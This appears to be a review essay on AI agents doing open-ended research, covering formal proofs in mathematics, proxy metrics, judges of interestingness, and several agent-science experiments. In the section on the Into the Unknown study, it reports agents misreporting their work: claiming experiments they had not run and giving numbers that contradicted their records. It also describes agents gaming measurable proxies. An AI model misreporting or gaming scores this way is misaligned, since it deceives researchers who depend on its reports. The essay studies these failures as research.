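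Even with formal checking, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem says. Whether it does is one of four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posed about AI-written Lean code. Torres points out a mismatch in a November paper from OpenAI. The paper determines the minimum number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices, even when division is allowed, but its Lean code covers only calculations without division. For the Riemann proof, by contrast, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the standard formal statement, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof.

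Biomedicine has no equivalent of a proof checker. As with AutoDiscovery's surprises, false positives outnumber true ones when few candidates are right. If 10 of 1,000 treatments work, and trials detect 80% of those but wrongly approve 5% of the rest, only 14% of the approved treatments work. A reliable proof checker accepts only correct proofs, however rare they are, so a longer search takes more computing but adds no false results.

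Testing a medical hypothesis can also take years, and a negative result may be due to a flawed test. Eddy Palmer, for example, missed stomach bacteria because he used an unsuitable stain. Agents can generate medical hypotheses as fast as proofs, but testing the hypotheses would still be slow, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that fixed targets would work equally well in medicine.

### Which questions get a target

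If checkable problems are the ones that agents solve, laboratories have a reason to prefer them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which over 2,600 people have signed, explains that software can check formal proofs without human help, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and use the results to train their models. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* says the industry has put extraordinary resources into this. So there is good evidence that AI companies are drawn to work on problems that are easy to check.

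The declaration also warns that mathematicians may come to choose questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think they are important. It gives no measurements, and a few months of results are not enough to show such a change. Researchers could look for it by comparing the topics of new papers before and after October 2026, both in areas that are easy to formalize and in areas that are hard to formalize. The closest evidence so far is Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists use AI more in topics with plenty of data.

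Replacing a vague question with one that has a score also narrows inquiry. Tao lists several aims of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a proxy for the rest. He expects this link to weaken if AI companies push hard to increase the number of solved problems, as Goodhart's law would predict.

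Mathematicians want a version of the Riemann proof that they can understand, but the length of its code is easier to measure. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that the original had 17.5 million lines. Volunteers cut it by about a fifth, and then Anthropic produced a version with 478,000 lines. Contributors made more than 2,000 further changes, but the length hardly changed, and the number of statements the theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the simplification effort is stuck in a local minimum and needs a bigger step, though he was judging after only two days and had been working on a rival version. Still, contributors seem to have run out of small ways to improve the score well before anyone had the proof mathematicians want.

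A search that stops once it finds the answer may also miss the by-products of people working on the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years in graduate school on a problem that an OpenAI model later solved. That time led to some of the work Yuen is proudest of. This is one researcher's experience, and researchers who spent years on a hard problem and got nothing from it are less likely to write about it.

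AI proofs can have by-products too. Moshkovitz found ingredients in the Unique Games proof that are interesting in their own right, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Alpöge used an argument from OpenAI's release. In both cases the company had published the argument as well as the answer. In a September thread collected in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, Tao (2026) describes the opposite case, where a company runs the whole search in private and the solution adds almost nothing to mathematics.

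Some valuable work begins before there is a problem to solve. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Alan Turing, who noticed in 1936 that a clerk mechanically following rules could be treated as a mathematical object. Nobody could have set that discovery as a target for an agent, because stating the target would have required already having the idea.

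### Proofs that nobody understands

A solution can be certain to be correct and still explain very little. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao argues that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

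Tao divides work on a mathematical result into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up the first two. Tao expects unread proofs to pile up at the later stages, and wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining results and less for being first. He considers the last stage the most valuable, partly because AI systems learned from theories that people had organized.

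Fortnow and the computer scientist William Gasarch offer a partial reply in a dialogue on their blog. Fortnow says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems, and that a researcher with a related conjecture can now ask an AI to adapt the old proof. If so, human understanding is less necessary for producing the next theorem. People would still need it to decide which theorems are worth proving, unless AI takes over that task too, which Fortnow thinks may happen soon.

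The disagreement is partly about values, but whether people can recover the ideas in AI proofs is a factual question. They recovered a good deal within weeks in the case of the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz at first found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help, and noted unclear steps and irrelevant citations. By the end of October she had studied it with Khot and others, again using AI, and was giving talks that explained the new code.

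The Riemann proof is much harder to digest. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration, the GRH Polymath project, to extract a readable proof from the verified code. As Torres reports, it has four aims:

- to coordinate checking and simplification
- to produce a proof that people can read
- to sort out the related literature
- to study the new mathematics in the argument

Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 intermediate statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright. The verified code guarantees that a complete argument exists, so unlike readers of a human draft, readers of the guide do not risk spending years on a proof that turns out to be false. But the project's main aim is a proof that people can follow, and Lean cannot check whether they can.

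### Alignment research and its stand-in scores

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. No program can verify that a model will do so in every situation, so researchers measure proxies, such as how often a model misbehaves in staged scenarios.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a report on experiments with older Claude models, showed how such a proxy can mislead. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Some training on quite different material carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

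An agent that saw only the test score could have mistaken the direct training for a success. The researchers detected the problem because they had other measurements that the training did not target. A laboratory that delegates such work to agents would need to hide some audits from them. Even hidden audits would become less reliable if the laboratory repeatedly used them to choose among the agents' methods, because it would favor methods that happened to suit those audits.

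Wen and colleagues' nine Claude agents far outperformed two researchers at training a strong model under a weak supervisor. The agents had a better target than most alignment researchers do, because the experimenters had the correct labels and could score each method exactly. But this kind of training is meant for a future in which models know more than their human supervisors, who will not have the labels. The agents' score of 0.97 is therefore excellent evidence that they can raise a well-defined score, but weaker evidence about the problem that the score represents.

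Agents are also becoming good at deciding which experiments to run once they have a metric. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. The standard for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, and efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

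This undermines the idea that people will keep an advantage in choosing experiments while agents carry them out. It leaves open whether agents can judge if a metric is worth pursuing, because *TasteVal* supplied the metric. That judgement was the difficult part of Kutasov and colleagues' work, where efficient experiments aimed only at the test score would have led to the wrong conclusion sooner.

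## Attempts to specify what makes a finding interesting

An agent that chose its own questions, without a metric like the one in *TasteVal*, would need a way to tell which ones are interesting. A question or result is interesting if it is worth pursuing further, even before anyone knows its uses. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) require a scientific idea to be both new and valuable, by which they mean correct, plausible, feasible or useful. They add that the lack of standard measures leaves judgements of ideas "vague and subjective".

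### What one can specify

Someone who sends an agent to look for interesting results can write down a goal, but there are other things to write down instead.

| What one specifies | Example | What it leaves open | How a search can meet it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end state | A proof of a stated conjecture | The route | Satisfy the wording but not the meaning |
| A measure without an end state | Novelty or Bayesian surprise | The route and where it leads | Produce differences that don't matter |
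| A judge | A person or model that rates results | The route, the result and the reasons for liking it | Find whatever the judge overrates |
| A procedure | Vary the conditions and record what changes | The results and the terms that describe them | Vary conditions that teach nothing |
| Limits and a budget | Five years of funding and some safety rules | Everything else | Spend the money on easy work |

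An end state gives the firmest test, but someone has to be able to state it in advance. A measure doesn't require that foresight, but it can keep rising while the search yields no new knowledge, as novelty did in the unenclosed maze. A search limited only by a budget has no score to inflate, but whoever sets the next budget still has to judge afterwards what the work was worth, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did when it reviewed its scientists.

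### Experiments without a hypothesis

The procedure with the best historical record is exploratory experimentation. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used this name for experiments that no specific theory drives, typically in periods when scientists lack even the concepts for a theory. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four parts in Steinle's account:

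- Vary the experimental conditions systematically.
- Look for regularities of the form "if this, then that".
- Revise the existing concepts, or form new ones, if they can't express the regularities.
- Strip the experiment down to the conditions that the effect needs.

Charles Dufay worked this way on electricity in Paris in the 1730s. Experimenters then thought of electricity as a single thing, the power of a rubbed body to attract small objects. Some had reported repulsion, but others dismissed it as the pull of something else nearby. Dufay changed the surroundings until that explanation no longer worked, and kept a scrap of gold leaf floating above a rubbed glass tube.

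He then varied how and how strongly he electrified the bodies, their size and material, the distance between them, and what stood near them. At first he found only one rule, that an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, passes electricity to it when it comes close, and then repels it. The other results seemed to follow no rule. He got a clue when he brought a third electrified object up to the floating gold leaf. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a resin, attracted it. This baffled him, so he tried many other materials, and they fell into two classes.

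Dufay proposed that there are two kinds of electricity, one typical of glass and the other of resins. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. This made his earlier rule a special case, because a body that receives electricity from another receives the same kind.

As with Turing's idea about the clerk, nobody could have set this result as a target in advance. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to a later book by Steinle, argues that scientists can test hypotheses only if they have a reliable language for stating them. In July 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. Other researchers easily repeated the experiment but could not describe it in terms of attraction and repulsion, and an account of one battery, one wire and one needle often took half a page. By early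 1822, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had each found a way to describe such effects, but their descriptions were incompatible. Ampère wrote of forces acting at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday wrote of lines of force that act only by contact. They had started from the same discovery and done much the same kind of experiments, yet developed different sets of concepts, both fruitful.

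The procedure is incomplete as an instruction to an agent because it doesn't specify which conditions to vary. Ten conditions with five settings each give about 9.8 million combinations, and Dufay used judgement to choose among them. The historical cases also leave out anyone who varied conditions for years and found nothing.

Researchers can explore in this way while pursuing a set question. Elliott's modern example is research on whether very small particles are toxic. The researchers don't know which properties of a particle predict harm, so they vary size, shape, surface charge and many others. They found that surface area can matter more than mass, the usual measure of a dose. A smaller mass of particles can do as much harm or more if its total surface is larger. Elliott argues that such planned work can still be exploratory, because some of the experimenters Steinle described also knew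 which effect they wanted, such as a current from a moving magnet, and were exploring when and how it would occur.

### Asking a model what is interesting

A judge can supply some of the judgement that a procedure lacks. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model as a judge to fix a weakness in learning progress, the curiosity reward that resists noisy televisions. An agent can go on making progress at trivial things, such as arranging the silverware in slightly new ways. OMNI trains an agent on a large set of tasks and repeats these steps:

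1. Estimate how much the agent's success rate on each task has changed recently, and give more training to tasks where it has changed most.
2. Describe the environment to a language model, list the tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
3. Multiply the training weight of every task that the model considers boring by 0.001.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and draw the next tasks accordingly.

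One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 impossible ones. If the agent were progressing equally on all 105 possible tasks, it would spend 14% of its training on the interesting ones without the judge and 99% with a perfect judge.

The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, 9 with learning progress alone and 3 with tasks chosen at random. Including the boring tasks, it learned 82, 55 and 4 respectively. It probably learned so many boring tasks with so little direct training because the skills overlap. For example, an agent that can collect wood once can do it again.

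The judge did almost as well as a perfect filter that used the researchers' own labels. But the judging was easy, because the tasks labeled boring were repeats of interesting ones or, in further tests, combinations and synonyms of them. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognize redundancy, but it provides little evidence about whether one can recognize a good scientific question.

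*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a later version, adds a second check. A language model cannot process a whole archive of tasks at once, so it generates each new task from a few related ones. A judge then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and admits it only if it is interestingly different, much as a researcher checks the literature before publishing.

Zhang and colleagues expect any judge of this kind to go wrong once a system optimizes for its ratings, as Goodhart's law predicts. Such a system might be a task generator trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. Zhang and colleagues propose to keep correcting the judge with human feedback, but they did not test this.

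### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, a site where visitors bred pictures with no common goal, depended on its users' tastes. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images. In each session, an agent with no assigned target bred pictures as the site's users had, starting from a published picture or from random ones. After 20 generations, it published one result with a title. New copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each set-up six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

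To measure variety, the researchers used a network that turns each picture into a point, with similar pictures close together. A program picks 100 pictures that are far apart and draws a sphere of equal radius around each. Visual coverage is the smallest radius at which the spheres contain the whole archive, so a more varied archive has a larger value. Semantic coverage is calculated the same way from captions that a model writes for the pictures. A third score reflects how well the archive depicts 1,824 common objects.

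| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Common objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| The model, default set-up | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| The model as 1,000 agents | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

By default, the model's archives were no more varied than those from random choice. Their visual coverage differed by 0.002, less than the standard error of the random figure (0.005). The model's choices did produce pictures that looked more like real objects, but it kept breeding from the same pictures, and its archives filled with dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. When the researchers substituted random actions for a quarter of the model's choices during sessions, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and the pictures were just as recognizable.

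The most striking failure occurred when agents could see their previous ten turns. Visual coverage fell to 0.512, far below the score for random choice. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, displays the top-rated pictures from a run of this kind. Every one is the lid of a soda can seen from above, with a title such as "Pop Top" or "Photorealistic Can Top". The raters gave each lid the maximum rating of 5.00, even though they had no memory of the agents' sessions and saw other pictures from the archive for comparison. Agents saw the top-rated pictures when choosing a starting point, which probably led to more lids.

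The 1,000 agents were all the same model, each given a different personality description. One, for instance, was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay". In runs with ten personalities, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive, and this one published many nearly identical red rectangles. With 1,000, an agent seldom found its own kind of picture among the 100 it could choose from, so it probably had to start from another agent's. The increase in visual coverage closed about three quarters of the gap between the default set-up and people.

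Some of that variety was worthless, however. Between 10% and 20% of the 1,000-agent archive consisted of busy, mostly grey textures that depict nothing and rarely appeared in other set-ups. Even with these textures, the archive's semantic coverage was slightly higher than that of the human one. Earle and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the textures score well with many agents at once because each agent can find something in them that matches its own preference. They compare the textures to "fooling" images, which a network confidently identifies as an object although people see only a pattern. If they are right, adding personalities to one model makes it harder for a single kind of object to score well with all the judges, but leaves them all vulnerable to the same fooling images.

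Gemini 3 Pro was a worse judge than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and concentrated more on perfecting a few forms. Both models date from 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. The human figures also come from a single archive, made by people who chose to spend time on the site.

The agents' networks were better organized than their archives. When the researchers changed single connections in a skull that agents had bred, it mostly stayed a skull, unlike the one Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent. In the skull bred by people, changing a single connection could open the mouth or close an eye, but no single connection did this in the agents' skull. This is only one picture, but it fits the idea that searching without a target improves a network's structure even when the judge is mediocre.

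### Which theorems mathematicians single out

A formula for interestingness is easier to inspect than a judge's preferences. Programs that look for new mathematics mostly rely on a single measure, such as the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) checked such measures against mathematicians' choices.

Most of the data came from Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Others appeared on lists such as "100 theorems", and the documentation referred to 1,684 by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. These groups overlap very little. Each figure below is the chance that a measure ranks a theorem from the group higher than another theorem in the same branch of mathematics, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

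| Measure | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the chain of earlier results it rests on | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once someone has proved it | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model that sees only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
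| All those features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features did better than any single measure. When the language model was also given the proof, it matched the combined features on main results and named theorems and beat them on listed ones. Adding measures of later use to the features available from the start did not improve performance, which is encouraging for an agent that has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

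Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights for the features and compared it with separate weights for each group. On main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the separate ones 0.783, so the shared ones kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the improvement over guessing. For listed and named theorems, they kept 99% and 98%. They favour theorems with a proof that is long for the statement and draws on a deep chain of results from several branches. Giving each branch of mathematics its own weights did not help, although individual authors did have small, stable preferences.

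The method does much worse at choosing between similar theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them. After trivial variants were removed, the features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups. But nearly all of this success came from how well the theorem fitted the preceding text in its file, which had been written to lead up to it. Without that information, the success rate was 33%, compared with 21% for guessing, and even this small advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of variant.

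Definitions were also difficult. The features available from the start scored 0.609, the language model 0.549 and later use 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do, which is hard to know in advance. This difficulty is a serious problem for an agent meant to explore, because the most important thing Dufay did was form a new concept.

Mathematicians may single out a theorem for reasons other than interest, such as its value in teaching. These scores also come from theorems whose authors were not trying to score well. An agent rewarded by the same weights could add needless steps to a proof and borrow lemmas from distant branches of mathematics, which would raise the theorem's rank without making it more interesting.

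### Changing the objective during the search

If people can't write a measure without flaws, they can still correct the flaws when they appear. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SAGA that automates this process. A planner proposes objectives, an implementer turns them into programs that compute scores, and an optimizer searches for candidates with high scores. An analyzer then examines the best candidates for problems, and the planner revises the objectives. Scientists can take part in both the planning and the analysis, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the system.

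In one application, SAGA designed antibiotics against *E. coli*. Its initial objectives were high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, and it had to avoid the structures of existing drugs. With fixed objectives, the optimizer alone exploited the activity score and produced poor drug candidates. In the fully automatic version, the analyzer detected that drug-likeness fell as activity rose, and that the top candidates contained too many chemical groups that the body quickly breaks down. The planner added scores for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and more of the later candidates passed all the researchers' checks.

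Du and colleagues made 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to cross. Only one of the four also did little harm to two kinds of human cell at its effective dose. That molecule was unlike any known antibiotic, but the team says its potency and ability to enter bacteria need improvement. One candidate in 28 is a reasonable start for drug discovery. However, the laboratory tests covered only molecules from the full system, so the evidence that changing the objectives helped comes from computed scores. One of those scores was drug-likeness, which the system had added to its own objectives.

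Another application gives a more direct test of whether a revised objective is a better proxy. SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to a protein that matters in cancer treatment. The team tested 24 of them, and three attached. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), while none of the standard measures did so significantly. With only three successes and several scores compared, this result could still be due to chance.

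SAGA changes how it measures success, but people still choose its overall goal. For example, it can discover that a good antibiotic has to survive in the body, but it doesn't evaluate whether antibiotics are the right thing to look for.

### Can a written criterion be good enough?

One position, a natural extension of Stanley and Lehman's argument, is that any written criterion becomes an objective once a search selects by it, and can then mislead the search. The soda-can lids support this. Nobody asked for cans, but high ratings from the model had become the goal, and the search got stuck on lids because the model rated them too highly. The argument also applies to revising the criterion, because whatever guides the revision is another criterion.

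The opposing position is that a criterion is good enough in practice if it is learned from people, revised when it fails and spread across many judges. Its defenders can accept that every criterion eventually fails, because human referees have blind spots too and a criterion only has to be useful until someone corrects it.

Each part of this recipe has some support, but none of these studies tested them together. Gangloff's weights came from people, but no search has tried to exploit them. SAGA revised its objectives, but it was working toward goals that specialists already understood. Earle and colleagues used many judges, all running on the same model.

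Revising a criterion also depends on noticing its failure soon enough. Anyone can see at a glance that an archive is full of can lids, and chemists already knew which chemical groups break down too fast. If a field takes ten years to realize that a line of work was dull, a bad criterion can waste ten years of effort.

A criterion learned from people will also reflect their present tastes. Most contemporaries who knew Faraday's concepts found them almost unintelligible, and this changed only after James Clerk Maxwell began to put them into mathematical form in the late 1850s. A judge trained on the opinions of 1840 would probably have preferred Ampère's concepts. It might still have supported Faraday's work, because his experimental discoveries won universal praise, but using it to decide which concepts to keep would have been harmful.

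Learned judges are already good at discarding repeats, and they can help rank finished theorems. There is much less reason to trust them to judge close variants or new concepts. A laboratory could use them for the easier decisions and still make some choices at random, since random choices helped in the Picbreeder experiment. For new definitions, Gangloff suggests that an agent keep them provisionally and judge them by their use, though Faraday's lines of force would have had to wait more than 30 years for that judgment.

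## AI agents asked to explore without a metric

In the autumn of 2026, several research groups gave AI agents a topic or a direction but no metric to improve. The groups still had to judge the quality of the research. Their results range from agents that recovered most of what human scientists had found to agents that produced nothing acceptable, and much of that variation comes from how the groups judged the work.

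### A research community of six agents

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced a simulated research community where agents choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in a shared archive. Its first tasks had scores, but *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) removed the scores.

Each run has six agents: three use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They work for 300 turns without internet access or human help. A newcomer cannot read the archive or contact the others during its first 20 turns.

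Du and Chung expected agents without a score to drop hard questions for easy ones and then argue that the easy ones were important. They added two mechanisms to prevent this:

- **Supervisor:** a GPT-5.5 agent that has published a paper gives up research to supervise the others. Each of them must propose a direction and keep to it for at least 60 turns. The supervisor refuses nearly all requests to change sooner, but may not suggest topics.
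- **Reflection:** every 50 turns, each agent reviews its own work as an outside expert would. It might have to consider whether it has overstated its results or is only making small variations on one method. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews for every agent, so one model's taste influences the whole mixed group.

At the end, another agent combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

### Judging by rediscovery

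For the main test, Du and Chung chose three papers that a leading machine learning conference had selected for oral presentation. The agents received each paper's question and experimental materials, but not its findings. Before the runs, the researchers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 criteria. GPT-5.5 checked whether each agent's report stated these findings and supported them with evidence. An author of one of the papers, who didn't know which system had written which report, agreed with 64 of the 66 judgements they reviewed.

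The comparison systems were Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to other agents, and AI Scientist-v2, which explores a tree of experiments. Both had at least as much time for experiments as Station's average. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three language models.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program trained on a box-pushing puzzle plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
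| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a network with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Without the supervisor and the reflection, Station still recovered 57.9% of the criteria on the puzzle question, three times as many as the best competing system. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps the mixture of models or the shared archive. Du and Chung did not test these separately.

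After 100 turns, Station's average was already 61.2%, so the remaining 200 turns added almost nothing that this test measures. The agents may have been exploring questions outside the papers, but one of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 for concentrating on minor details.

Because the agents can't see the findings, they can't aim at them. However, a report could score zero even if it answered the question better than the original paper did. Some models may also have seen the puzzle paper during training, since it appeared in April 2025. Du and Chung reply that the models recover few of the findings when simply asked, and that a report also needs experimental evidence. Chung co-wrote the puzzle paper, so a test with papers chosen by outsiders would be more convincing.

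Rediscovery is a natural test in mathematics too. In a talk at Cambridge, Aggarwal (2026) presented a system that poses its own conjectures and tries to prove them. The test was to recover homology, an established way of describing the holes in a shape, from data on polyhedra.

Two of Station's tasks had no source paper. One concerned "subliminal learning", in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data that contain only numbers. The second model learns through a small add-on to its network. The agents found that the trait passed on best when the add-on was of medium size, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. But a later study by Lawrence Feng found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each size. The agents' result would still have passed a rediscovery test, because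 it matched the human one.

They also found an apparently new way to pass on the trait at one large model size where this had failed. Training only the earlier layers of the network raised the rate at which the second model chose cats from 4.4% to 30.2%, and the method also worked for four other animals.

The other task was to reduce errors in models that interpret images. The agents halved the output of one component in each of the last two layers, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested this change on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%, so the agents' small sample had greatly exaggerated the effect. The idea was still useful, since another model gained 12.7 percentage points.

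Other people can check Station's mathematical constructions directly, so these results depend less on anyone's opinion. Wesley reports that the results included a new infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and a much better bound for a problem of Erdős. The agents also wrote theorems explaining how the constructions work, which makes the constructions easier for mathematicians to build on.

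### Conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research that nobody had done yet, so there were no findings to recover. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and set the conditions for a successful follow-up. About half of the directions were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions. Nine agents received the original papers, code, data and all the scientists' conditions. They had no time limit and produced 135 papers in total.

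None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Some of these failures came from carelessness rather than fabrication. Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two sizes, but its launch program left out four at the smaller size. The agent then checked its progress against the program's incomplete list and concluded that all 41 experiments were finished.

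None of the papers succeeded, partly because each had to pass every item on a long checklist. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed 84% of the items specific to each research direction. If an agent has an 84% chance of passing each of 20 independent items, it will pass all 20 only 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items in each category, 4 of Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' standard for the research itself.

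The strictness of the rule does little to excuse false claims, though newer models made fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of their 15 papers, Opus 5.5 on 4, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Astra was also the judge, so bias toward its own papers may have increased its lead.

Fixed conditions also penalize some behaviour that is normal in exploration. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement, but it reported this or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work. The researchers accept that changing the scope can be reasonable in research, but it means the agent has not followed the direction it was given.

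Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to test understanding directly in *EurekaBench*. In each of 26 problems from six fields, an agent starts with a puzzling observation and has four hours to run experiments, mostly in simulators, and find a mechanism that explains it. The researchers measure how well the mechanism predicts new data and use 306 yes-or-no questions to test what insights follow from it. For an Antarctic ice shelf, for example, the mechanism should explain why ice deforms differently when stretched and when compressed. Two language models answer the questions and can run further experiments to do so.

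| Who found the mechanism | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions satisfied | Problems that failed basic scientific checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two agents predicted equally well but differed by 13 points on insight, so predictive accuracy is a weak proxy for understanding. The comparison with people is less fair because the human figures represent everything scientists have achieved on each problem so far, not a four-hour attempt, and some of the questions came from those scientists' findings.

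The agents were told that insight would count, but Geng and colleagues found that they mostly treated the problems as exercises in prediction. Station's agents behaved similarly on the question about memory and time, often trying to improve the network's memory, which they could measure, and paying less attention to how the network represents time. Evidently, agents still optimize whatever else they can measure when the official score is removed.

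### Swarms that outran their readers

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a narrow topic or a whole field to explore, along with scientific papers and computing tools, but no metric. The standing instruction was to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. A fresh agent reviewed each result.

After a few weeks, the agents had many notes, formal proofs and article-length drafts covering five areas of the physical sciences and optimization theory. In a sixth area, they proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has yet tried. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a proof assistant has verified some of the results. How well these findings apply to the rest depends on whether the checked part is typical.

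A full review could reject much of the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which AI screened 700 of Erdős's problems and flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that reviewers graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. They also cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which an agent spent six days on each of two research questions that human teams were also working on. Experts rejected both of the agent's papers. Both projects used older models than most of the swarms did.

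Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, one study found that nine model judges shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent ones. In the formula for correlated judges, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Human reviewers also miss a lot. In controlled trials, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts.

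### Why the results differ

The scoring rules alone could reverse which system looks more successful. None of Station's nine rediscovery runs averaged more than 83.3% of the criteria, so Station would have scored zero or close to it under Lee and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule. If Lee and colleagues had reported the average share of items passed, Astra's 84% would have looked better than Station's 62.7%. Neither comparison shows which agents are better researchers, because the tasks were so different.

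People had already answered Station's rediscovery questions using the same materials, but some of the national laboratory scientists' ideas may not work. The swarms had the most freedom, because an agent with a whole field to explore can abandon a failing idea and write up a successful one. Picbreeder's users had the same advantage over the automated runs that had to reproduce a particular picture.

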